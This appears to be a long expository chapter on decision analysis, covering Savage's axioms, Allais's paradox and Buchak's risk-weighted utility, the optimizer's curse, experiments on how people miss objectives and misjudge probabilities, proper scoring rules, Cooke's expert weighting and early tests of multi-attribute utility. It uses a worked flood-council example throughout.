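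Many writers call the second condition the *sure-thing principle*. Baccelli and Hartmann write in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage used the name for an informal idea that motivated both the second and third conditions, and that he hardly mentioned it again once he had stated them. The second condition plays the same role as independence in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. The choices people make with Ellsberg's urn violate the second condition.

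Savage proved from these conditions that the decision maker ranks acts by expected utility, with exactly one probability function and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and unit. The probabilities are derived from the preferences, much as an analyst infers a hydrologist's probability from choices between bets.

Savage's result requires preferences over acts that nobody could perform. The council would have to rank an act under which all 400 homes flood even if the river stays within its banks. Some philosophers also object to defining belief through preference, since a person who didn't care what happened could still think rain is more likely than snow.

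Both theorems show that if the council's preferences satisfy the axioms, they can be represented as ranking options by expected utility, with some utility function (and, in Savage's theorem, some probability function). Neither theorem shows that the council's preferences do satisfy the axioms, or that they should. The case for step four therefore depends on whether the axioms look compelling on reflection. The strongest disagreement has been about the independence axiom.

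### Allais's problem

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many sensible people violate independence. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between A and B and the second between C and D:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 | Average prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
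| B | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 | $2,409 |
| C | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 | $816 |
| D | $0 | $2,500 | $0 | $825 |

Many people choose A over B because they do not think the chance of an extra 100 dollars is worth a one-in-a-hundred risk of ending up with nothing. They also choose D over C because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize.

No utility function allows both choices. Let $0 have utility 0, $2,500 utility 1 and $2,400 utility m. Choosing A over B requires

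m > 0.33 + 0.66m, so 0.34m > 0.33, so m > 0.971.

Choosing D over C requires

0.33 > 0.34m, so m < 0.971.

Changing the shape of the utility curve doesn't remove the contradiction, because m cancels on tickets 35 to 100. A and B give the same prize on those tickets, and so do C and D. On the other tickets, A is identical to C and B to D.

Savage at first made the popular choices. As Smith and von Winterfeldt recount, he accepted that the example described people well but did not give up the axioms as a standard. He restated the problem as a table of numbered tickets, like the one above. In both problems, the choice makes no difference if the draw produces a ticket from 35 to 100. For tickets 1 to 34, both offer the same options, 2,400 dollars for certain or a 33-in-34 chance of 2,500. Savage therefore concluded that one of his original choices had been a mistake, and he changed it. He held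 that a person who has tentatively accepted a theory should look for cases where it seems to go wrong and settle each one by reflection, in which deduction "will typically be of little relevance."

His reply describes how reflection affected his own preferences, and it persuades people who agree that tickets 35 to 100 don't matter. Someone who chose A because it was certain can answer that those tickets are what make it certain. Counting how many people choose A and D doesn't settle the matter either. BSPS's *Risk and Rationality*, a review of a book by the philosopher Lara Buchak, observes that the mismatch between Savage's theory and people's actual choices may be irrelevant from a normative point of view.

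Describing the prizes more fully can reconcile the popular choices with the axioms. Getting nothing after turning down a certain 2,400 dollars may be worse than getting nothing in a lottery that nobody expected to win. If so, ticket 1 has a different consequence in B than in D, and the choices no longer conflict with independence. A decision analyst would treat the incomplete description as a flaw in step one. If councillors care about the blame they would face for gambling away a safe option, the analysis needs an attribute for blame. But the analyst has to find out whether they do care, because if analysts can explain any choice by assuming a new feeling, the axioms no longer rule anything out.

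### Buchak's risk-weighted theory

Buchak thinks that people who choose A and D can be rational without any redescription. In expected utility theory, aversion to risk comes entirely from the shape of the utility curve. She argues that, besides utilities and probabilities, people have a third attitude, which is how much weight they give to outcomes in the worse states compared with the better ones.

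Arrange an act's utilities from lowest to highest, u₁ to uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. The risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

One way to value a gamble is to start with the utility of its worst outcome, which is guaranteed as a minimum, and add each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person has r(p) below p. Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* has two characters, Eulalie, who maximises expected utility, and Rhoda, who has r(p) = p². For a coin toss that pays 100 units of utility or nothing, the value is 50 for Eulalie and 25 for Rhoda.

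Whether the theory yields Allais's pattern depends on r and on the prizes. If utility is proportional to money, the values in dollars are:

| Lottery | r(p) = p | r(p) = p^1.2 | r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| B | 2,409 | 2,398 | 2,363 |
| C | 816 | 658 | 277 |
| D | 825 | 661 | 272 |

A mildly cautious person chooses A and D, as many people do. Rhoda is so cautious that she prefers C to D as well.

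Adopting this theory would change step three as well as step four. A lottery with probability p of the best consequence and 1 − p of the worst would have the value r(p). If a council like Rhoda answers 0.6 to a standard gamble, its utility for the sure outcome is therefore 0.36. Suppose the council's answers for the flood consequences were 0.84, 0.18, 0.3 and 0.6. After squaring them and applying the formula, the levee scores 0.58, the buyout 0.36 and doing nothing 0.32. The levee still comes first, but the buyout moves above doing nothing. The analyst would also need to ask other questions to find r, because standard gambles alone cannot separate it from utility.

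The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued that Rhoda is really an expected utility maximiser. He combined each outcome with the act that produced it to form a new, more detailed outcome, and gave these outcomes utilities whose ordinary average equals Rhoda's risk-weighted value. Buchak accepted that the construction is consistent but denied that the new numbers mean anything. In one example, outcomes with original utilities of 3, 5, 5 and 6 get new utilities of 5.1, 5.5, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome now has the lowest number. Subtracting 3 from each original utility, which should change nothing, gives new utilities of 0, 2.2, 2.2 and 1.2, in a different order.

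Pettigrew also treated the value of an act as an estimate of how well it will turn out. Eulalie and Rhoda each value three acts: betting on heads, betting on tails, and a sure 50. Eulalie's values are 50, 50 and 50, and Rhoda's are 25, 25 and 50. Whichever way the coin lands, Rhoda's estimates are worse, with squared errors that add up to 6,250, compared with 5,000 for Eulalie's. Buchak replied that a decision theory has to rank acts, not forecast their results. Rhoda ranks the sure 50 first, and no other act beats it in every state. She would also reject a measure that counts all errors equally, since she cares more about being right when the outcome is bad. This reply seems fair, but Buchak acknowledged that it means a person who follows her theory cannot be seen as trying to estimate the value of acts accurately in the ordinary sense.

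### Choices over time

Another argument for independence applies to choices made in stages. MIT OpenCourseWare interprets the axiom as a condition of *dynamic consistency*, meaning that the decision maker does not change their mind after the coin toss.

Suppose an official first announces whether the winning ticket is in the range 35 to 100. If it is, the person receives the fixed prize for that column. If not, they choose between 2,400 dollars and a 33-in-34 chance of 2,500. At that point the two problems look alike. Someone who planned to take the safe money in the first and gamble in the second must abandon one of the plans, unless the prize they have already missed still affects them. The mildly cautious person in the table above would gamble, because the gamble is worth 2,412 dollars to them.

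This can cost money. In the first problem, offer this person one dollar to hear the announcement before choosing between A and B. They prefer A to B plus a dollar (2,400 against 2,399). What they do depends on how they think about their own future choices:

| Way of choosing | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Takes the dollar, plans to take the safe money, then gambles if the ticket is from 1 to 34 | B plus a dollar |
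| Sophisticated | Foresees the change of mind and refuses the dollar | A |
| Resolute | Takes the dollar and keeps to the plan | A plus a dollar |

The naive chooser could have had A but ends up with something they ranked below it. The sophisticated chooser avoids this by refusing both free money and free information. As a result, they end up one dollar worse off than the resolute chooser whichever ticket wins. An expected utility maximiser never has a reason to turn down free information.

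Buchak agreed that the naive chooser is irrational, but denied that the sophisticated and resolute choosers are. Her critic Briggs held that the sophisticated chooser also fails, because the person could have had A plus a dollar by taking the dollar and then the safe money. Buchak answered that sophisticated choice makes sense only if we think of a person as a series of selves, each able to choose only for the present moment. On that view, no single self can choose A plus a dollar. The earlier and later selves are like two players in a game who each do the best they can and make no mistake, yet reach a result that both would gladly exchange for another. If instead a person is one agent who lasts through time and can settle on a plan, they can choose resolutely and lose nothing.

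The argument therefore depends on whether rationality applies to single choices or to whole plans, and Buchak did not try to decide between the two. Her answer is coherent in both cases, so the staged argument does not force anyone to accept independence, though it does show what giving up independence involves. Resolute choice would be difficult for a town council, because an election may replace its members between the plan and the later decision. The council could bind its successors with a contract, but it would have to pay a lawyer to solve a problem that does not arise under expected utility.

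Briggs also pointed out a practical drawback of Buchak's theory. An analyst usually solves a decision tree from the ends back to the start, replacing each later choice with a single number. In Buchak's theory, a branch has no fixed value, because its contribution depends on how it compares with the rest of the tree. This is a serious inconvenience for trees with many stages.

### Sensitivity analysis

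A council that accepts the axioms still needs probabilities and a utility function it can trust. Keeney wanted sensitivity analysis to cover both. Setting the expected utilities of the levee and of doing nothing equal gives a flood probability of 0.28, below which doing nothing ranks higher.

Let q be the probability that the river floods. Doing nothing has utility 1 if the river stays low and 0.3 if it floods, so its expected utility is 1 − 0.7q. The levee has utility 0.84 unless the river floods and the levee then fails, which has probability 0.2q and lowers its utility by 0.66. Its expected utility is therefore 0.84 − 0.132q. The two are equal when

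1 − 0.7q = 0.84 − 0.132q, so 0.16 = 0.568q, so q = 0.28.

The buyout, at 0.60, cannot overtake the levee, which scores 0.708 even if a flood is certain. The analyst can find a threshold for every other input in the same way:

| Input | Value used | The levee ranks first if the input is |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flood | 0.5 | above 0.28 |
| Probability that a levee fails in a flood | 0.2 | below 0.58 |
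| Cost utility of 20 million dollars | 0.6 | above 0.28 |
| Scaling constant for cost | 0.3 | below 0.58 |
| Scaling constant for flooding | 0.6 | between 0.26 and 0.87 |

The flood probability deserves the most attention, because a figure below 0.28 is quite possible and the council could learn more about it. An error in the engineers' levee estimate would change the ranking only if it were large.

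Changing one input at a time can make a choice look more robust than it is. The levee still ranks first if only the flood probability drops to 0.35 or only the failure probability rises to 0.4. If both change, doing nothing ranks first, with an expected utility of 0.755 against the levee's 0.748. The levee beats doing nothing when q(0.7 − 0.66f) is greater than 0.16, where q is the probability of a flood and f is the probability that the levee fails in one. An analyst can draw this boundary as a curve and ask the experts which side of it their estimates fall on.

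It also helps to know how much expected utility a wrong choice would lose. If the true flood probability is 0.2, building the levee has an expected utility 0.046 lower than doing nothing. If it is 0.5, doing nothing has an expected utility 0.124 lower than building. A council that thinks the two probabilities are equally likely to be right should build.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if every estimate of expected utility is unbiased, the estimate for the top-ranked alternative tends to be too high. Each estimate contains some error because the analyst had limited time, data and money. An alternative ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its errors happened to be favourable. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper in *Management Science*.

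Their simplest case has three alternatives with the same true value. The estimates are unbiased, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Any one estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three is too low only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations. The essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook figure of about two standard deviations for 30 alternatives. A longer list in step one is more likely to include a good alternative, but it also makes the winner's score less trustworthy.

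The effect shrinks when the alternatives really differ, because luck then matters less to which one wins. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse", published new figures after a consultant, Tim Nieman, found an error in their simulation. The true values of the three alternatives are equally spaced, and both the spacing and the overestimate are in standard deviations of the error:

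| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of choosing the best | Average overestimate, as first published | Average overestimate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The corrected curse shrinks much more slowly. With a gap of one standard deviation, the decision maker picks the best alternative almost three times in four but is still disappointed by about half a standard deviation on average.

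The optimizer's curse is worse when the errors in the alternatives' scores are independent. In the flood example, the alternatives share a utility function, and two of them share the probability of a flood. An error that raises every alternative's score by the same amount favours none of them, so it doesn't add to the curse. An error in the levee's failure rate does add to it, because it affects only the levee's score.

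Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the result of the analysis as evidence about an alternative's true value instead of as the value itself. Before seeing the results, the analyst states a prior distribution for the true values and judges how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule then combines the two, and the decision maker ranks the alternatives by the revised averages. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimate V has an independent normal error with standard deviation e, the revised value is

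m + [s² / (s² + e²)] (V − m).

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the formula pulls every estimate towards the prior mean, and pulls noisy estimates furthest.

The correction removes the disappointment on average if the prior is right. Suppose the true values of three alternatives vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the estimates also have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages about 1.2, while the true value of that alternative averages about 0.6. The formula halves each estimate, which brings the average of the highest down to about 0.6.

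If all the estimates are equally accurate and have the same prior, the correction doesn't change the ranking. If their accuracy differs, it can change the choice. Suppose someone offers the council a new kind of inflatable barrier with an estimated expected utility of 0.80, but an error of about 0.15 because nobody has used one on a river like this. The levee's estimate is 0.774, with an error of only 0.05. If the council's prior for flood plans has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the revised values are 0.75 for the levee and 0.70 for the barrier, so the correction moves the barrier from first place to second.

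The weak point of the adjustment is the prior. One commenter on the essay objected that the adjustment merely produces another batch of estimates but, unlike the old ones, the new estimates allow for the selection. Another objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. That objection is harder to answer, because a council that set its prior mean at 0.8 would still rank the barrier first, and it has no flood plans of its own to check that figure against.

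Organisations that make many similar decisions can estimate the prior from their own records. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, did this at Meta, which runs randomised experiments on its products and launches the changes that look best. The measured effects of the launched changes were too high, as the theory predicts. Their method estimates a prior from the data and shrinks each experiment's result by its own amount. In simulations and in tests at the company, it reduced the bias more than existing methods did. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, recalls a paper he co-wrote on the same problem in decision trees, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, which also used a hierarchical Bayesian model. For a single flood plan, the nearest substitute for Meta's records is a set of earlier levee projects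 in other towns, with the forecast for each one, its final cost and how often it held.

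## Experiments on listing objectives and judging probabilities

Shrinking estimates towards a prior allows for noise in the scores, but it doesn't help a council that forgot to list wetland as an objective. Researchers have measured how often people leave out objectives they care about. A larger and older set of experiments tests how well people judge probabilities.

### How many objectives people leave out

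Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, ran three studies with business students on decisions the students had faced. Each student first wrote down every objective that mattered to them. They then went through a master list of about thirty objectives, ticked the relevant ones and marked those that matched something they had already written. A ticked objective without a match was one the student cared about but had not thought of.

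Two studies concerned the choice of an MBA programme, which the students had already made. In the third, students were choosing a summer internship at the time. They had a week to think about their objectives and received a reminder after about three days. The table gives averages per student:

| Decision | Students | Objectives ticked | On the student's own list | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme, full-time students | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
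| MBA programme, executive students | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The students missed slightly more than half of their objectives each time, and the week of thinking made no visible difference. Many of the missed objectives were important. Among the full-time students, 10 per cent had not listed the objective they later ranked first, and 71 per cent had missed at least one of their top five. The executive students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Of these, 35 per cent had missed their top objective and 79 per cent had missed at least one of their top five. The internship students rated importance from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.4 to the objectives they had listed and 6.8 to those they had missed.

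In the internship study, Bond and colleagues checked whether students were ticking objectives just to look thorough by adding one that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees. It got an average rating of only 2.9, so the students were not rating everything highly. Laziness is also a poor explanation. If some students had stopped writing early, those with the shortest lists should have recognised the most new objectives, and they did not.

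A more serious problem is that the items on the master lists overlap. The internship list included enhancing one's résumé, becoming more attractive to employers, working at a respected company and possibly getting a full-time offer from it, all of which are largely means to a good job. Bond and colleagues chose not to separate means from ends, because the same objective can be an end for one person and a means for another. But only a missing fundamental objective distorts the ranking in step four, so the council should not assume that half of its attributes are missing. However, students matched their own objectives to the list generously, which made their lists look more complete than they were. One student paired "provides an enjoyable environment" with making good networking contacts.

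The paper also describes a case that resembles real consulting. In the mid-1990s Seagate Technology, then the world's largest maker of disc drives, had bought about a dozen software firms and wanted common objectives for them. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompting them with topics such as customers and shareholders, then sent each one a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, and only one had named more than half. The executives approved the combined list as a group but were not asked individually which of the 39 they accepted, so some may have approved objectives they did not hold. Even so, an hour with an expert interviewer clearly did not get a complete list from any one executive.

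Bond and colleagues offered no direct evidence that incomplete lists of objectives lead to worse decisions. Leaving out an objective does no harm if all the alternatives perform equally well on it.

### Which prompts help

In a follow-up paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked why people miss so many of their objectives. They had 94 students list their objectives for buying a poster, then showed them a longer list and asked why they had left objectives out. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, about half said they had thought too narrowly and about a third said they had not thought hard enough.

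To test the first explanation, the researchers went back to the 2008 data and divided each master list into four groups of similar objectives. For each student, they ranked the groups by how many objectives the student had thought of unaided. The full-time MBA students had thought of an average of 2.60 objectives in their top-ranked group and 0.58 in their bottom-ranked group. The researchers calculated that these figures would have been 1.84 and 1.36 if the groups made no difference. They took the larger observed gap as strong evidence of narrow thinking.

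The calculation overlooks a selection effect like the optimizer's curse, because a group can rank first partly by luck. Suppose a student ticks 14 objectives, in groups of 4, 4, 3 and 3, and had thought of a random 6 of them. On average, the group with the most of these 6 would contain 2.5, and the group with the fewest 0.6. The real figures are so close to these that the reanalysis is hardly evidence of narrow thinking.

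The experiments in the same paper are more informative. Twenty doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, then added 4.5 more when given headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". There was no control group, so either the headings or the second attempt could have produced the gain. The researchers therefore gave 158 new MBA students only one attempt, with headings, four sample objectives, or no help. Students with headings listed more objectives than those without help (12.7 against 9.2), but both groups missed 7.9 objectives on the master list. Those who saw examples missed 10.8. Memory researchers have similarly found that seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall.

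The largest experiment had 295 MBA students list their objectives for an internship and then try again. One group simply reviewed their lists. The others first read that people usually list less than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt and can find more with a little effort. They then received different requests:

| Request at the second attempt | Average number added | Students who added any |
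|---|---|---|
| Review your list (no message) | 0.55 | 20% |
| Message, add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Message, add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Message, add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Message, add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Message, add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The students had started with 6.4 objectives on average, so the message alone added more than 40 per cent. Headings added little beyond that. Students listed more objectives when given higher targets, though most fell well short of nine.

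The students rated the added objectives about as important as the original ones (7.23 against 7.28), which suggests that the target did not encourage padding. The message had told them to expect this, which may have influenced the ratings. The dissertation students, who had not read the message, also rated their additions almost as highly as their first lists (7.3 against 7.7).

Bond and colleagues recommended that people first list their objectives alone, then try to roughly double the list, and then look at anyone else's. In a group, each member should do this before the discussion starts. For the flood council, that means collecting a separate list from every councillor before the analyst shows them an example from another town.

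### Using objectives to find alternatives

People also overlook alternatives. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, reported five studies that also showed people a master list. Universität Bayreuth's press release on the paper, *Entscheiden ohne Tunnelblick*, gives the main figures. About 200 students thought of ways to get what they wanted from an internship, but came up with only 37 per cent of the options they later considered relevant. Only 44 per cent had thought of the option they later rated best, and 10 per cent had thought of all their top three. On average, the options they missed were as good as the ones they found.

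In one example, an intern decides halfway through the internship that they would like a permanent job at the company. Most students suggested working longer hours, trying harder or taking on responsibility. Few suggested asking the boss what it would take to be hired, although the students later saw that this was by far the most promising option.

The other four studies tested whether thinking about objectives helps, as value-focused thinking predicts. Among about 400 students, those who had their goals clearly in mind found twice as many options as those who had not thought about them. The gain in quality seems more modest, since the options found with goals in mind were rated higher in 58 per cent of cases. The most effective help was a full list of objectives with instructions for using it, which raised the number of options by 53 per cent. Extra time alone did not produce the same gain.

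Seeing objectives can sometimes make up for inexperience. *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* found that experience and seeing objectives each improved the quality of people's ideas, and that objectives helped both beginners and experienced people. Siebert and Keeney write in *Decisions* that the task was to find a title for an academic paper. Undergraduates who saw objectives wrote titles as good as those of graduate and doctoral students who did not.

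Keeney, who proposed value-focused thinking, co-wrote the 2008, 2010 and 2015 papers, and nearly all the participants were students. Experiments on several decisions consistently found that people miss objectives and options, but teams with no stake in the method have yet to confirm how much the remedies help.

Unlike people, who list too few objectives, language models list too many. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert asked GPT-4o mini, a small model released in 2024, for objectives in six settings for which decision analysts had already published a set. They scored the answers from 1 to 7 on nine properties. The individual objectives scored well, with a median of 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable, but the sets scored badly, with 2.75 for completeness and 2 for conciseness. The model usually produced 20 objectives, many of them means, even when told to leave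 means out. In two settings, step-by-step guidance and an expert's critique together cut the list to six objectives and raised the score for avoiding redundancy from about 2 to 5. Keeney thought the model's lists for evacuating buildings were "better than most individuals could create" but unfit for evaluating alternatives. Much stronger models now exist, so the scores are better evidence about this model than about the limits of the technique.

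### Ranges that are too narrow

Raiffa and Schlaifer discovered the main problem with step two when they collected probabilities from engineers and marketing specialists. They asked for ranges, from the 25th to the 75th percentile of each expert's distribution, that should have contained about half the true values. Raiffa recalled that only a third fell inside. If the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges needed to be more than 50% wider to contain half the true values. The experts did better when the questions concerned total assets instead of gains and losses.

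Marc Alpert and Raiffa then tested whether practice helps, in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, written in 1969 and published in 1982. Students gave percentiles for ten quantities they were unlikely to know, such as the number of eggs produced in the United States in a year. They then saw their results and answered ten more questions. The share of true values that fell between their 25th and 75th percentiles rose from 34 per cent before this feedback to 44 per cent after it, most of the way to the ideal of 50. The extremes improved less. Only 2 per cent of true values should fall outside the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile, but 34 per cent did before feedback and 19 per cent after it.

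The errors at the extremes matter most for rare disasters. A council that asks for an estimate of the highest river level in a thousand years relies on the part of the distribution that people judge least accurately.

Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that people's overconfidence depends greatly on how the question is worded. People were most overconfident when they named a single range that they were 80 per cent sure contained the answer. They were less overconfident when they gave the low end and the high end in separate questions, and less still when they also gave a middle value. One explanation is that each question makes people search their memory again, and the question about the high end brings to mind reasons why the value might be high. Even so, people's ranges were sometimes only 40 per cent as wide as they should have been.

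Also in 2004, Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin gave people a range and asked how likely it was to contain the answer. People were much less overconfident than when they had to make up a range for a given probability. Juslin's group explained the difference by the small number of cases that people can call to mind. For example, the proportion of remembered floods that stayed below five metres is, on average, a fair estimate of the true proportion, but the spread of a few remembered floods is usually too small because a short list rarely includes the extremes.

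The Stanford interview protocol is consistent with both results, since the analyst asks about the two extremes separately and uses the probability wheel to get a probability for a given river level. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein designed the protocol decades before these experiments, so the results give it some support, although nobody in the experiments received the whole interview.

### Scoring a forecast

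To compare forecasters, researchers need a measure that rewards honesty. The obvious penalty is the distance between the stated probability and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. This encourages exaggeration. Suppose a hydrologist believes that the probability of a flood is 0.7:

| Probability the hydrologist reports | Expected penalty, distance | Expected penalty, squared distance |
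|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the plain distance, the hydrologist does best by claiming to be certain. Squaring the distance makes the honest answer best for any belief p, because a report of r has the expected penalty p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which is smallest when r = p. A rule with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. The *Brier score* is the average squared distance over many forecasts, and lower scores are better. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible if that event then happens.

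Ranges can be scored in a similar way. For an 80 per cent range, the penalty can be its width plus ten times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. If the river reaches 7 metres, the penalty is 2 + 10 = 12 for a range of 4 to 6 metres and 4.5 for a range of 3 to 7.5 metres.

According to Smith and von Winterfeldt, scoring rules came from meteorology and statistics, and decision analysts developed them further. Robert Winkler and Roy Poses, for example, evaluated physicians' estimates of patients' chances of survival. Researchers distinguish calibration from *resolution*, the ability to give different probabilities to different cases. Suppose 80 of 100 levees hold. One engineer gives each levee a 0.8 chance of holding. A colleague gives 80 of them a 0.95 chance, of which 76 hold, and the other 20 a 0.2 chance, of which 4 hold. Both engineers are perfectly calibrated, but a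 council could learn only from the colleague whether its levee is one of the riskier ones, and the colleague has the better Brier score, 0.07 compared with 0.16.

If the colleague had rounded every forecast to 1 or 0, the Brier score would have been 0.08, still much better than the cautious engineer's. A poorly calibrated forecaster can therefore still have useful knowledge. Poor calibration may also have little effect on a particular choice. For instance, the flood council's levee still ranks first if its chance of holding is 0.6 instead of 0.8.

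### Weighting experts by their record

When several experts disagree, the analyst can average their distributions equally or give more weight to those with better records. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method for weighting experts by their records. Experts answer the council's questions along with some *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These divide the possible values into four bins, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers.

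The method then measures how far the expert's actual shares, s, are from these ideal shares, p:

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

For a perfectly calibrated expert answering M seed questions, 2M × I approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. Over ten seed questions, an expert whose bins contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 true answers scores about 0.002, and one whose bins contain 0, 5, 4 and 1 scores about 0.68.

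Each expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by an information measure, which is higher when their distributions are narrower. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Experts can't make up for bad calibration by giving very narrow ranges, because calibration scores vary by factors of hundreds and the information measure varies much less.

Performance weights will look good on the questions used to set them, so a fair test sets the weights with some seed questions and measures accuracy on the rest. In 2008 Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time in 14 past studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of them, a result that chance could easily produce. Abigail Colson and Cooke published a larger test in 2017, using 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. They set the weights with 80 per cent of the seed questions, and performance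 weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies.

The measure multiplies calibration by information. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted distributions were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. Performance weights therefore suit a council that wants a sharper estimate. The case for them is weaker if the council is mainly worried about being surprised by an extreme flood, because equal weights were better calibrated.

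### From quiz questions to the expert's interview

Researchers running quiz experiments can check answers at once and randomly assign people to different questions, so the experiments provide good evidence that question format affects overconfidence. But the participants are usually students answering questions outside their field, without an analyst to explore their assumptions or challenge their ranges. A council therefore cannot use these experiments to predict how wide a hydrologist's ranges will be after an interview with a trained analyst.

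Practice with quick feedback can greatly improve probability judgments. American weather forecasters have given probabilities of rain since the 1960s and learn the result within a day. When they give a probability of 0.7, it rains about 70 per cent of the time. A hydrologist who forecasts the highest river level before 2060 gets no such practice, because the result won't be known until then.

Cooke's studies come closer to the council's situation because they use real experts and interviews. Their evidence depends on the seed questions resembling the real ones. An analyst could ask the council's hydrologists for the highest levels at other gauges on similar rivers where they have not seen the records. That would test their knowledge of rivers and whether their ranges are the right width, but not their judgement of how an upstream dam or a changing climate will affect this river.

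To find out whether the interview itself improves accuracy, researchers would have to randomly assign experts to a full interview or a written questionnaire with the same questions, then score both groups once the true values were known. For quantities such as next year's peak flow at fifty gauges, that would take about a year.

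## Experiments on utilities, weights and the axioms

No instrument can measure the council's true utility for a 20 million dollar levee the way a river gauge can eventually check a hydrologist's forecast. Researchers have therefore compared fitted utility functions with people's own choices, or with their answers to a differently worded question.

### Does the fitted function predict choices?

In one of the first such tests, twenty Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings. Yntema and Klem (1965), in *Telling a computer how to evaluate multidimensional situations*, wanted a computer to make decisions as a particular person would. The landings varied in cloud ceiling (100 to 5,000 feet), visibility (a quarter of a mile to five miles) and remaining fuel (15 to 250 gallons). Yntema and Klem fitted the multilinear form by "interpolation between corners", where the corners were the eight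 landings with each factor at its best or worst value.

Each pilot then picked the safer landing in each of forty pairs. Keeney reported that Yntema and Klem found the agreement between the pilots' and the computer's choices satisfactory. The gap between the two computed scores and the degree of conflict between the factors helped to predict whether the computer would choose correctly. Factors conflict strongly when, for example, one landing has a much higher ceiling and the other much more fuel. Yntema and Klem suggested that the computer should leave the difficult pairs to the pilot.

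Fischer (1972), in *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities*, compared different ways of building the function:

- With *rating scales*, people score each level of an attribute from 0 to 100 and weight the attributes by importance.
- With *dollar trade-offs*, they say what each difference from a standard level is worth in money.
- With *additive utility*, they answer standard gambles, and the analyst adds up the results.
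- The *R(V) method* resembles Howard's approach. The analyst builds a value function without risk, then finds one curve that converts value into utility.

In the first experiment, six students at the University of Michigan judged imaginary compact cars. Three attributes described 12 of the cars and nine described another 18. Each student scored whole cars in three ways: on a 0 to 100 scale, in dollars above or below a standard car, and by standard gamble. They then built a model using each of the first three methods. One student did not finish. The table gives the median gap between two sets of scores for the other five, after Fischer had rescaled all the scores to run from 0 to 100:

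| Scores compared | Whole cars, 3 attributes | Models, 3 attributes | Whole cars, 9 attributes | Models, 9 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and dollars | 10 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Ratings and gambles | 16 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Dollars and gambles | 22 | 10 | 15 | 9 |

Breaking the judgement into parts removed roughly half of the disagreement between methods, but it did not make the methods agree more on the order of the cars.

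In the second experiment, ten students judged all 27 combinations of three salaries, three cities and three kinds of work. Fischer presented the standard gamble as a realistic choice. The student could accept a job offer that expired that day, or turn it down for a chance p of getting the best job in a few weeks and have to take the worst job otherwise. On the 100-point scale, the R(V) and additive utility models were both off by a median of 9 points from the student's own utility for a job. When students judged the same job twice, their two judgments also differed by an average of 9 points, so the models predicted about as well as any model could.

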